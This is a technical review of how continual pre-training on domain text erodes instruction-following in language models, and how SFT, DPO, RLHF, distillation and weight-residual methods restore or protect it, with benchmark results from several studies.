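# Can supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF restore instruction-following after continual pre-training on domain text?

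## What continual pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF do to a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict general text from the web, books and other sources, then train it to answer requests. An organisation that wants the model to know more about medicine, law or its own products can train it further on text from that field, which is called continual pre-training (CPT). After CPT, the model is often less likely to follow instructions such as "answer in three bullet points". Developers then try to restore this ability with the methods that created it, chiefly supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). How much of the ability they restore, and how much domain knowledge the model loses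 in the process, depends partly on what each method does to the model.

### From base model to assistant

Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the next-token loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, give it in this form:

$$L_{\text{next}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

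Here θ stands for the weights, T for the number of tokens in the text and w_t for the token at position t. P_θ is the probability the model gives that token, given the tokens before it. The higher the probability the model gives the actual text, the smaller the loss. This stage produces a base model. If given a question, it may well add three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. CPT uses the same loss and changes only the text.

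SFT turns the base model into something that answers. People, or another model, write example answers to prompts, and training raises the probability of those answers:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the example answer, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, y_t is the answer's token at position t, and y_{<t} is the sequence of answer tokens before that position. The calculation is the same as in pre-training, except that the data are prompts paired with example answers and the sum covers only the answer's tokens. The model therefore learns to respond to requests but isn't trained to write them.

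Preference training usually follows. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that became standard, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The team fine-tuned GPT-3, a base model, on roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 further prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings, a second network that gives any answer a score. In the last step the language model wrote its own answers to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning pushed it towards answers with high scores. RLHF in this form maximises

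$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim P_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over prompts x and over answers y generated by the model in training. The reward model's score is r(x, y). P_ref is the probability of an answer under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree and becomes large when the model in training produces answers that the reference model would almost never give. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

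A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the language model can learn to produce strange answers that score well but read badly. The largest InstructGPT model was trained with the penalty, and contractors preferred its answers to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. However, scores on some public tests fell, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax.

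DPO reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective and solved it on paper. The best possible model under that objective gives each answer its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: it equals β times the logarithm of P_θ/P_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to one prompt share that last term, so it cancels when they are compared. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from a fixed list of answer pairs:

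$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In each pair, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one, and 𝔼 now averages over the pairs in the list. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β again controls how closely the model stays to the reference. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives one half. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. It depends only on this relative change, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely. DPO also needs less memory than standard RLHF because it uses two models, whereas RLHF holds four in memory according to the survey by Wang, Ramnath and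 colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*.

The reference model matters a good deal when developers use these methods for repair. After CPT, the natural reference is the domain-trained model, usually with some SFT on top. The assistant that existed before the domain training appears nowhere in either formula. The penalty therefore protects the new domain knowledge, and it protects whatever damage the domain text left behind just as firmly, unless the preference data push against that damage. A result from Elcock (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, fits this reading: when SFT carried a KL penalty, a stronger pull towards the reference model meant less change from the original behaviour. That is welcome when the reference model is healthy. If it is damaged, the same pull would presumably slow the cure. (On-policy distillation, which has a teacher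 model score every token of the student's own answers, can put the original assistant back into the training.)

### Where the domain stage goes

Developers also call the domain stage mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final training that prepares a model for use. A team can add domain text at two points in training.

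A team can start from the base model, run CPT, and then do all the instruction training itself. *ClimateGPT* (2024), a project to build a model for climate research, used this order because domain training after instruction tuning might erase some of the newly gained skill. The drawback is that the team has to do more instruction training. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath et al., 2024) notes that Meta used about 10 million hand-annotated examples to instruction-tune Llama 3, and that the developers of Llama and Qwen, two widely used model families, have not published their instruction data. An outside team therefore has to train with less data.

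A team can also start from the instruction-tuned model, run CPT on it, and repair what breaks. This looks economical because someone else has already paid for the instruction training. Sometimes it is the only option. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow* that some developers, such as Microsoft with Phi-4, withhold the base model for safety reasons. Recent clinical work still takes this approach. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help* (2026) describes running CPT on an instruction-tuned model, then merging the result with the original to keep its instruction-following.

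Only a model that was already instruction-tuned can lose instruction-following during continual pre-training. A base model has to learn it for the first time in later training. Papers tend to call this later training "alignment" in both cases, meaning any training that brings answers closer to what people want. *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models* (Li and Lee, 2024), for example, describes one conventional procedure, in which continual pre-training of an existing model is followed by "subsequent alignment operations" such as supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, and notes that many projects start with a model that has already been aligned. A good final score can therefore mean either that later training restored instruction-following or that it taught the skill for the first time.

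*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, each with 13 billion weights, after training both on Traditional Chinese text and then fine-tuning them on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers. GPT-4 scored their answers to 80 translated questions out of ten. The model that started as a base model averaged 6.13, and the one that started as a chat model averaged 6.46. Meta's original chat training, which was much more extensive than this fine-tuning, still seemed to help after CPT and SFT, but only by a third of a point, and with 80 questions even that difference is uncertain.

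Losing the ability to follow instructions is a case of catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. It follows from the formulas above because a network keeps all its abilities in one shared set of weights, and the next-token loss on legal text has no term for following instructions. Training will change the weights behind that ability whenever the change improves the prediction of legal text.

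In an early demonstration, Li and Lee trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a billion tokens of general Traditional Chinese text. When asked in Chinese about Mexico City, the new model repeated the same sentence about the city's long history over and over. Across 2,000 Chinese prompts, the share of duplicated four-token sequences rose from 10% to 55%. The base model's share was 80%, so continual pre-training had closed well over half of the gap between the chat model and the base model. Part of the increase came with the change of language, because the original chat model had answered nearly all the Chinese prompts in English. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose slightly from 46.6% to 49.1%, so the repetition did not come with a loss of general knowledge.

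*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes work on "spurious forgetting", a drop in scores that occurs when a model loses the connection between a task and knowledge it still has. In principle, a little retraining could restore that connection. If the model has lost the knowledge itself, restoring it would require the original data or something close to it. Which skills continual pre-training damages, and how badly, depends on the model and the domain text.

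### How researchers measure instruction-following

The most common test of instruction-following is IFEval, built at Google and introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas, and an answer entirely in capital letters. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and limits the answer to fewer than 487 words, which the program checks by counting them.

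IFEval yields four scores. A prompt-level score is the percentage of prompts in which the model obeyed every instruction; an instruction-level score is the percentage of single instructions obeyed. If a prompt contains three instructions and the model follows two, the prompt counts as a failure, but two of the three instructions count as successes. Each score then has a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring takes the answer exactly as written. Loose scoring also tries the answer without bold and italic marks, without its first line (often a greeting such as "Sure, here it is:"), without its last line, and with combinations of these cuts, and it accepts the answer if any version passes. This forgives trivial slips, though it can also pass an answer that was really too long. Zhou and colleagues published these results for two models of the time:

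| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Instruction-level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction-level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

The same GPT-4 answers score between 77% and 85% on IFEval, depending on which of its four scores is used. Papers report different scores, and some, such as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026), average all four, so IFEval results from two papers are directly comparable only if both used the same score. There are now harder tests of this kind, such as IFBench, which has 58 types of checkable constraint and is used in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026).

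IFEval measures only whether a model follows checkable constraints. A factually wrong answer passes if it is short enough, and a dangerous answer passes if it has the right format. Elcock tracked 15 aspects of behaviour, including safety, factual accuracy and response to instructions, while adapting models to new tasks, and found that they did not change together. A recovered IFEval score is therefore weak evidence that a model has become helpful or safe again.

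For qualities that no program can check, researchers ask a person or another language model to choose the better of two answers or to score each one. Human judges are slow and expensive, and the quality of a model's judgments is limited by the model's ability.

### The share of the loss recovered

Different experiments use different tests and models, so comparing them requires a common measure. A simple one is the share of the loss recovered:

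$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score after repair}-\text{score after domain adaptation}}{\text{original score}-\text{score after domain adaptation}}$$

Suppose an instruction-tuned model scores 80 on a test, falls to 50 after CPT on legal text, and climbs to 71 after SFT. SFT recovered 21 of the 30 lost points, or 70%. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which proposes a repair method that needs no retraining, uses the same ratio on a scale from 0 to 100. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, where a weak model's labels train a stronger one, also uses a ratio of this form. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, reports the "performance gap recovered".

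The ratio becomes unreliable when the loss is small. If a model's score drops from 80% to 78% and returns to 79.5%, it appears to have recovered 75% of the loss. But on a test of 541 prompts, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the whole loss. A final score one point lower or higher would have changed the recovery to 25% or 125%. If domain training raises the score, there is no loss to recover and the ratio is meaningless. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) warns of the same problem in weak-to-strong generalization.

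The recovered share also misleads when training starts from a base model, which has almost no instruction-following ability to lose. Llama 3's base model with 8 billion weights followed all the instructions in 9.06% of IFEval prompts, and in 9.80% after Jindal and colleagues trained it on a billion tokens of news. If a team used SFT to raise such a model from 10 points to 71, and the developer's own assistant scored 80, the formula would give 87%, even though the model had recovered nothing. The legal model above also finished at 71 against an original 80, but its share was only 70% because it started from a higher score. For models that start from the base, the gap to the developer's assistant, here nine points, is less misleading.

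The share also doesn't account for any losses the repair causes, so a method could score 100% by undoing the domain training altogether. *Spectral Unforgetting* therefore also reports the portion of the fine-tuning gains that survives the repair and the fraction of previously undamaged tests that stay within three points of the original model's scores.

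## Four instruction-tuned models trained on news and biomedical text: what they lost and how to avoid it

The simplest way to see what continual pre-training breaks is to run it on an instruction-tuned model without any repair afterwards. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, did this with four models: Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 8 billion. They trained each model separately on two small document collections, for one pass each. One collection holds 5,000 synthetic news passages in which some fact has changed, so the text often contradicts what the model had learned. The other holds 3,226 biomedical documents.

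Multiple-choice questions tested what the models had learned, with 500 on the news and 209 on biomedicine. Seven general tests checked how well the models had kept their earlier abilities: IFEval, a set of hard mathematics problems, a programming test, and four tests of reasoning and knowledge (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro).

### What the models lost

Plain next-token training on the news passages changed the scores, in percent, as follows:

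| Model | News questions | IFEval | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 → 40.9 | 80.7 → 65.8 | 49.9 → 24.5 | 78.7 → 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20.1 → 35.1 | 85.3 → 68.1 | 20.9 → 14.7 | 70.1 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 → 44.6 | 72.7 → 64.4 | 37.2 → 23.9 | 71.1 → 56.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 → 35.4 | 85.5 → 75.5 | 79.7 → 71.9 | 84.2 → 74.4 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise the IFEval losses as roughly 8 to 15 points, though Llama lost 17. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points in mathematics, half its score, but its scores on the four tests of reasoning and knowledge changed by no more than five points.

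The biomedical documents did much less harm than the news. IFEval fell by 5.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, stayed level for Llama, and rose by 2.4 for Qwen3. The team attributes this to the biomedical text being more familiar to the models, which answered 68% to 79% of the biomedical questions correctly before training. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, probably mattered too. The team picked whichever rate gave the best domain score, and for three of the models the biomedical rate was a quarter to a half of the news rate. Qwen2.5-3B had the same rate for both but still lost far more on the news (8.3 points), so the learning rate doesn't fully explain the difference.

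To find out why some skills declined and others didn't, the team also ran the seven tests on the four base models. The developers' post-training had greatly improved instruction-following, mathematics and programming, but had done little for the rest. For each model, the team then correlated each test's gain from post-training with its loss from the news training. The correlation was 0.98 for Llama, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3 it was only 0.56, which could easily be chance with seven tests.

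Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the training pushes a model back towards its base version. The strongest evidence comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where Qwen3's base version scores 56.5% and its instruction-tuned version 47.4%. Training the instruction-tuned version on the news raised its score to 53.9%, whereas general damage would have lowered it.

Reversion to the base model doesn't explain all the changes. Qwen3's base version also scores higher than the instruction-tuned version on MMLU-Pro (47.4% to 34.7%), yet training on news lowered the instruction-tuned version's score to 26.9%. Qwen2.5-7B ended up three points below its base model in mathematics. On IFEval, the models moved only part of the way back to their base scores. Llama lost about a quarter of the 70 points that post-training had added, and Qwen2.5-7B lost nearly two thirds of its 24.

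### Erased, or harder to elicit?

A model that behaves more like its base version may have lost the ability to follow instructions, or it may still have the ability but rarely use it. If it still has the ability, a little training should be enough to bring it back without overwriting much domain knowledge. Otherwise, the model has to be taught to follow instructions again.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found signs that some of what looks like forgetting is a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. For nearly 30 models, they counted the questions that each answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. The models included the Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math families, which Qwen's developers made by continual pre-training on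 code and mathematics. They found low to moderate forgetting, with more in the mathematics models.

Harmon and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that the models had become worse at keeping to a required format, constraint or role. For instance, a coder model asked who was president of the US might respond and then add code, often with answers embedded in it, which made the intended answer hard to extract. The problem eased when the prompt included a few worked examples. The researchers therefore warn that their measure of forgetting may include knowledge that the model still has but no longer produces on request.

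Both families started from base models, though Qwen's follow instructions better than most and so have more of that ability to lose. In tests by Padmanabhan and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scores 57% on IFEval, against 16% for Llama 3.1's. The success of worked examples shows that the models kept their knowledge, but leaves open whether they can still follow instructions without examples. Base models are good at continuing a pattern, so a few examples can restore the right format even in a model that can no longer obey an instruction on its own.

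Retraining is a better test, because a model should recover a surviving skill much faster than it could learn a new one. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tried it on mathematical reasoning. Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B, a base model that already solved about 95% of the test problems, and trained it on 579 of its own solutions, each about eight times. This left its accuracy unchanged but made its reasoning fragile. Twenty updates of instruction tuning at a high learning rate then cut its accuracy to 59%, even when Sheikh forced the model to begin by reasoning.

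Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of its extra loss compared with a model that had seen more solutions once each. Under a criterion Sheikh had set in advance, a recovery this small meant that the model had lost the skill. Retraining showed that it had not, because five updates on 160 new examples closed 98% of the gap. Twenty updates on answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics did just as well.

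So a skill may still be there when prompting fails to bring it back. The experiment was quite different from CPT, though. Sheikh used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the base model's ability to reason was never overwritten. Instruction-following may also be easier to erase, since post-training largely creates it, at least in Llama. The survey by Hou and colleagues describes related work in which freezing a network's bottom layers largely prevented "spurious forgetting", meaning forgetting that can be reversed.

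### Split-context distillation

Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't try to repair their damaged models. They looked for a way to teach the documents without doing the damage, and proposed a method they call Distillation via Split Contexts. It works in four steps:

1. Make two copies of the instruction-tuned model. The teacher stays frozen and the student trains.
2. Choose several sentences in a document, five in most of the experiments. For each one, everything before it is the prefix.
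3. Have the teacher read the prefix and predict the chosen sentence token by token. Have the student predict the same sentence without the prefix.
4. Adjust the student's weights so that its predictions move closer to the teacher's.

With I for the set of chosen sentences and s_i for the sentence at position i, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DiSC}}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{KL}\left(P_{\text{teacher}}(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(s_i)\right)$$

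Suppose a passage reports that a surgeon named Marta Ruiz has moved from Madrid to Lisbon, and a later sentence begins "Ruiz now operates at a hospital in". The teacher predicts "Lisbon" because the report of the move is in its context. The student's context lacks that report, so the student can match the teacher only by storing the move in its weights.

Next-token training would also teach "Lisbon", but it pushes the model towards the exact wording of every sentence, including stylistic choices that add no new knowledge. The teacher's predictions spread probability over all the words that would be plausible from the original assistant, so training puts less pressure on the student to change its general behaviour. The method also takes fairly little compute, because neither model has to generate text and one pass through each covers all the chosen sentences in a document.

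The team compared it with several ways of softening ordinary training. Each cell below gives the IFEval score, then the score on the news questions:

| Training on the news passages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 80.7 / 15.5 | 85.3 / 20.1 | 72.7 / 26.4 | 85.5 / 16.3 |
| Next-token | 65.8 / 40.9 | 68.1 / 35.1 | 64.4 / 44.6 | 75.5 / 35.4 |
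| Next-token with KL penalty | 69.8 / 40.1 | 64.9 / 33.7 | 70.0 / 37.4 | 77.8 / 30.8 |
| Next-token with LoRA | 75.9 / 35.6 | 80.8 / 31.0 | 68.5 / 45.0 | 88.0 / 29.9 |
| Next-token on rephrased passages | 63.9 / 42.9 | 65.0 / 37.4 | 61.0 / 38.1 | 49.9 / 32.2 |
| Next-token, learning rate chosen to limit damage | 76.7 / 36.3 | 82.0 / 33.9 | 69.7 / 38.5 | 83.7 / 32.6 |
| Split-context distillation, learning rate chosen to limit damage | 77.7 / 44.2 | 79.1 / 44.9 | 70.0 / 42.3 | 83.2 / 37.4 |

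For the last two rows, the team tried ten learning rates and kept the model with the best domain score among those that had lost no more than about five points on each of IFEval, mathematics and programming. Choosing the learning rate this way prevented most of the damage from ordinary training. Llama's IFEval score after ordinary training rose from 68.1% to 82.0%, while its score on the news questions fell by about one point. Models trained with split-context distillation kept about as much instruction-following as those given this gentler training, but learned more from the same documents, scoring 4 to 11 points higher on the news questions. On the biomedical questions, the gain was 7 to 9 points for the two Qwen2.5 models and about one point, or only two or three questions, for the other two.

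The KL penalty was unreliable. It preserved Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following but lowered its score on the news questions by seven points, and Llama did worse on IFEval with the penalty than without it. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with Qwen3 models fine-tuned on worked examples from science and other fields. A weak penalty didn't stop the forgetting, and a strong one limited learning without preserving the older skills.

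How close a model stays to the original on the domain text may be a poor guide to how well it follows instructions. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared divergence from the original model with the drop in IFEval score across six training runs per model. Larger divergence went with a larger drop on the news but a smaller one on the biomedical text. Six runs are too few to settle whether the two are related.

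LoRA preserved instruction-following much better than ordinary training in three of the four models, but it usually learned less. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, its results resemble those of ordinary training at the lower learning rate. The team ran LoRA at the rate it had chosen for ordinary training, so a rate chosen for LoRA might have worked better. Subspace tuning, a method from Chavan and colleagues, limits the updates differently. It breaks each weight matrix into directions ranked by strength and removes the part of every update that lies along the top 99% of them. Ordinary SFT on the science examples lowered the average score of models of various sizes by 30 to 40 points across five general tests, including IFEval. With subspace tuning, models of 8 billion weights or more stayed within about a point of their original average and learned the new task at least as well. The same study tried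 a KL-based repair on models that SFT had already damaged, but it recovered only part of the loss and undid some of the domain gains.

Rephrasing did worst of all. The original model rewrote each passage in its own words, and training on the rewritten text lowered IFEval scores further than training on the original passages did in all four models. This happened even though the rewritten text is on-policy, or nearly so, and researchers have found that on-policy training causes less forgetting when a model learns a task. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the larger drop on documents to the next-token loss, which training on rephrased text still uses.

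On-policy training can also make distillation from documents less effective. On two sets of questions about documents, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that distillation on the student's own text was consistently weaker than distillation on text the student had not written. A student that hasn't seen the document can't write the facts it is supposed to learn. Split-context distillation avoids this problem by using the document's own sentences.

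### Putting instructions into the domain stage

Another way to protect instruction-following is to keep training the model on it during the domain stage. Ke, Ming and colleagues (2025) adopted this approach in *Demystifying Domain-adaptive Post-training for Financial LLMs* after CPT severely damaged the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tested the model with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Its average score fell from 7.89 to 1, the lowest possible grade, after training on financial text. It fell to 1.01 after training on general text instead, so finance wasn't the cause. Much of that general text came from collections of tasks with answers, which suggests that such material gives little protection when a model trains on it as plain text.

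Ke and colleagues then mixed the raw text with instruction examples in a single run, keeping the usual loss for each. They cut the raw text to the size of the instruction set. The model scored 7.29 on MT-Bench, and DPO raised this to 7.36, about half a point below the original model. On average task scores, the mixed run scored higher than CPT followed by SFT.

The final model improved greatly on tasks that resembled its training examples, such as judging the sentiment of financial news, but its score on a multiple-choice test of financial knowledge fell from 65.7% to 64.2%. Its score on hard questions modeled on financial analyst exams rose from 34.4% to 55.6%, but nearly all of that gain came from DPO, which the team had aimed at this kind of reasoning.

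The instruction set in this recipe contained about three million prompts. IKnow, Zhang and colleagues' method, needs no instruction set because it turns the domain text into requests and answers. A parser picks out the phrases in each sentence. The program then either hides one phrase and prompts the model to fill it in, or prompts the model to list the sentence's facts as subject, verb and object. The model trains on these pairs in its usual chat format, as in ordinary SFT.

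The strongest result came from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, which the team trained on news articles and then questioned about them. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. It fell from 34.7 before training to 0.2 after plain next-token training of all the weights, while the IKnow tasks kept it between 35.5 and 36.8. With LoRA, however, next-token training reached 37.2, ahead of two of the three IKnow tasks. The IKnow tasks beat next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons, but many of the gains were only a point or two, and each came from a single run. The team didn't test instruction-following directly, so the main sign that the method protects it is that the score didn't collapse.

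*Mix-CPT* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines instruction data with a form of distillation. It starts from base models, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2 with 7 billion, and mixes general instructions and preferred answers into text from Wikipedia, mathematics or code. A frozen copy of the starting model supplies a target for every token. If the copy's highest-scoring next token differs from the one in the text, the method swaps the two tokens' scores and leaves the rest unchanged, so the model learns the correct token while keeping its other original predictions. A short round of SFT and DPO follows, on examples the model has already seen in the mixture.

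Mix-CPT improved instruction-following little over the usual sequence of CPT, SFT and DPO. The Llama models scored between 68.9 and 72.1 with Mix-CPT, depending on the domain, and between 66.5 and 70.9 with the usual sequence. Qwen2 scored about the same with both. Llama trained on the same instruction and preference data but no domain text scored 69.6, so the domain text had done little harm. All these Llama models scored at least eight points below Meta's own assistant, which scored 80.4. Jiang and colleagues had far less instruction data than Meta, and mixing it in earlier didn't make up for that.

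### When the model is already damaged

Prevention has to start with a model that still follows instructions. Split-context distillation uses the original assistant as both the student's starting point and its teacher, and a student trained by a damaged teacher would learn its faults. IKnow can preserve the habit of answering in the chat format, but its narrow tasks seem unlikely to restore a broad skill the model has already lost.

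A team that still has the original assistant and the documents can discard the damaged model and retrain. This takes little compute for 5,000 news passages, but far more for the roughly eight billion tokens that Ke and colleagues collected. A team that took over a domain model may have neither the documents nor the money to repeat the training. It would then have to repair the damaged model, and the amount of data needed depends largely on whether the model still has the lost skill in a recoverable form.

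## Llama 3 trained further on news: starting from the base model or the instruction-tuned one

Jindal and colleagues at Samsung Research compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B as starting points for continual pre-training. They gathered about two million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, so that the text would be new to the models. They trained both versions on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of it.

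The instruction-tuned version became steadily worse at following instructions. Its strict prompt-level score on IFEval fell from 35.3% to 29.2%, then 26.8%, then 22.6%. Nearly half of the drop came from the first tenth of the text. The base model, which follows few instructions anyway, barely changed. Jindal and colleagues recommend training the base model on new text and adding instruction-following afterwards, rather than training an instruction-tuned model on that text.

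They subtracted the weights of the original base model from those of the original instruction-tuned model and added the difference, which they call the instruction residual, to the news-trained base model. This required no further training. The resulting models scored 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.5% after the three amounts of news. These scores have a standard error of about two points, so the small gain over the original 35.3% could be chance, but the 15-point lead over the instruction-tuned model trained on a billion tokens is far too large to be chance.

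All these scores are low for Llama. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 35.5% in the Samsung tests, but 71.5% in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta. Even the most lenient of IFEval's four scores was only 54.8% in the Samsung tests. The prompt format may explain the gap, since the test software that Jindal and colleagues used sends prompts as plain text unless the user switches on the model's chat format. If so, the experiment measures how well the models follow instructions outside their usual chat format, and the losses in ordinary chat could be larger or smaller.

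### How the instruction residual works

Write θ for the full set of weights and r for the residual. The method consists of one subtraction and one addition for each weight:

$$r=\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base, after news}}+r$$

Suppose one weight is 0.40 in the base model and 0.46 in the instruction-tuned model, so its residual is 0.06. If training on news moves the base model's weight to 0.37, adding the residual gives 0.43.

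The same sum can be arranged differently:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{instruct}}+\left(\theta_{\text{base, after news}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The news moved the base weight by −0.03, and 0.46 − 0.03 is again 0.43. So the method is equivalent to adding the base model's change to the original assistant. Training the assistant directly on the news makes a different change, because each training step corrects the current model's own errors. Some of an assistant's errors on raw news probably come from its tendency to answer, and next-token training would weaken that tendency. The base model lacks this tendency, so adding its change should harm the assistant less. This fits the finding by Padmanabhan and colleagues that training an assistant on documents tends to push it back towards its base model.

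The technique comes from task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. They call the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its starting weights a task vector. Adding the vector to a related model can give that model the skill, and subtracting it can remove a behaviour. The instruction residual is the same difference as the chat vector, which Huang and colleagues used a year earlier to transfer Llama 2's chat training to models trained on other languages.

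The residual contains all the weight changes the developer made between the base and instruction-tuned releases. Fleshman and Van Durme (2024) note in *RE-Adapt* that for Llama 3, Meta used SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several answers for training. A domain team that adds the residual therefore gets the effect of Meta's preference training without needing the comparison data or the reward model. It also gets any faults that the training introduced, and it can't separate the instruction-following from the refusals or the tone.

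Cao and colleagues found that the newer Llama 3.1 base model did not make up for what Llama 3's post-training lacked. When they added Llama 3's residual to the Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion weights, the combination scored 51.9% on a test of using software tools. The Llama 3 assistant scored 48.9%, and the Llama 3.1 assistant, which had more extensive training, scored 82.1%.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

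The residual and the news training could interfere with each other, because a network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights. To check for this, Cao and colleagues predicted each combined model's score by adding the old assistant's score to the new base model's score and subtracting the old base model's score. Over more than 500 measurements at each of two model sizes, the predictions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the real scores. That figure is high partly because some tests are much harder than others, which any sensible prediction would reflect.

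The same rule can be applied to the Samsung results after a billion tokens of news. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, MMLU and MMLU-Pro test general knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All scores are percentages:

| Test | Original assistant | Assistant trained on news | News-trained base plus residual | Predicted by the addition rule |
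|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict, by prompt | 35.3 | 22.6 | 37.5 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K, loose | 75.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 72.6 |
| GSM8K, strict | 75.0 | 55.4 | 49.5 | 64.8 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.7 | 35.5 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 55.1 |

The rule works well except on strict GSM8K, where the combined model scored 15 points below the prediction. For all three amounts of news text, it even scored below the assistant that Jindal and colleagues had trained directly on the news. The prompt for this test includes five worked examples. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the format of those examples, while loose scoring looks for the right number anywhere in the output. The combined model could still solve the problems but often gave the answer in the wrong format.

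The base model's scores suggest that the problem began when the news training weakened its ability to copy a format from examples. Before that training it scored 49.6% loosely and 49.2% strictly, so it almost always copied the format. After 100 million tokens of news it scored 48.1% loosely but only 34.0% strictly. This damage didn't show up on IFEval because the base model's score there was low from the start. The residual contains only what Meta's post-training changed, and the original base model could already copy a format from examples, so the residual probably contains little of that skill.

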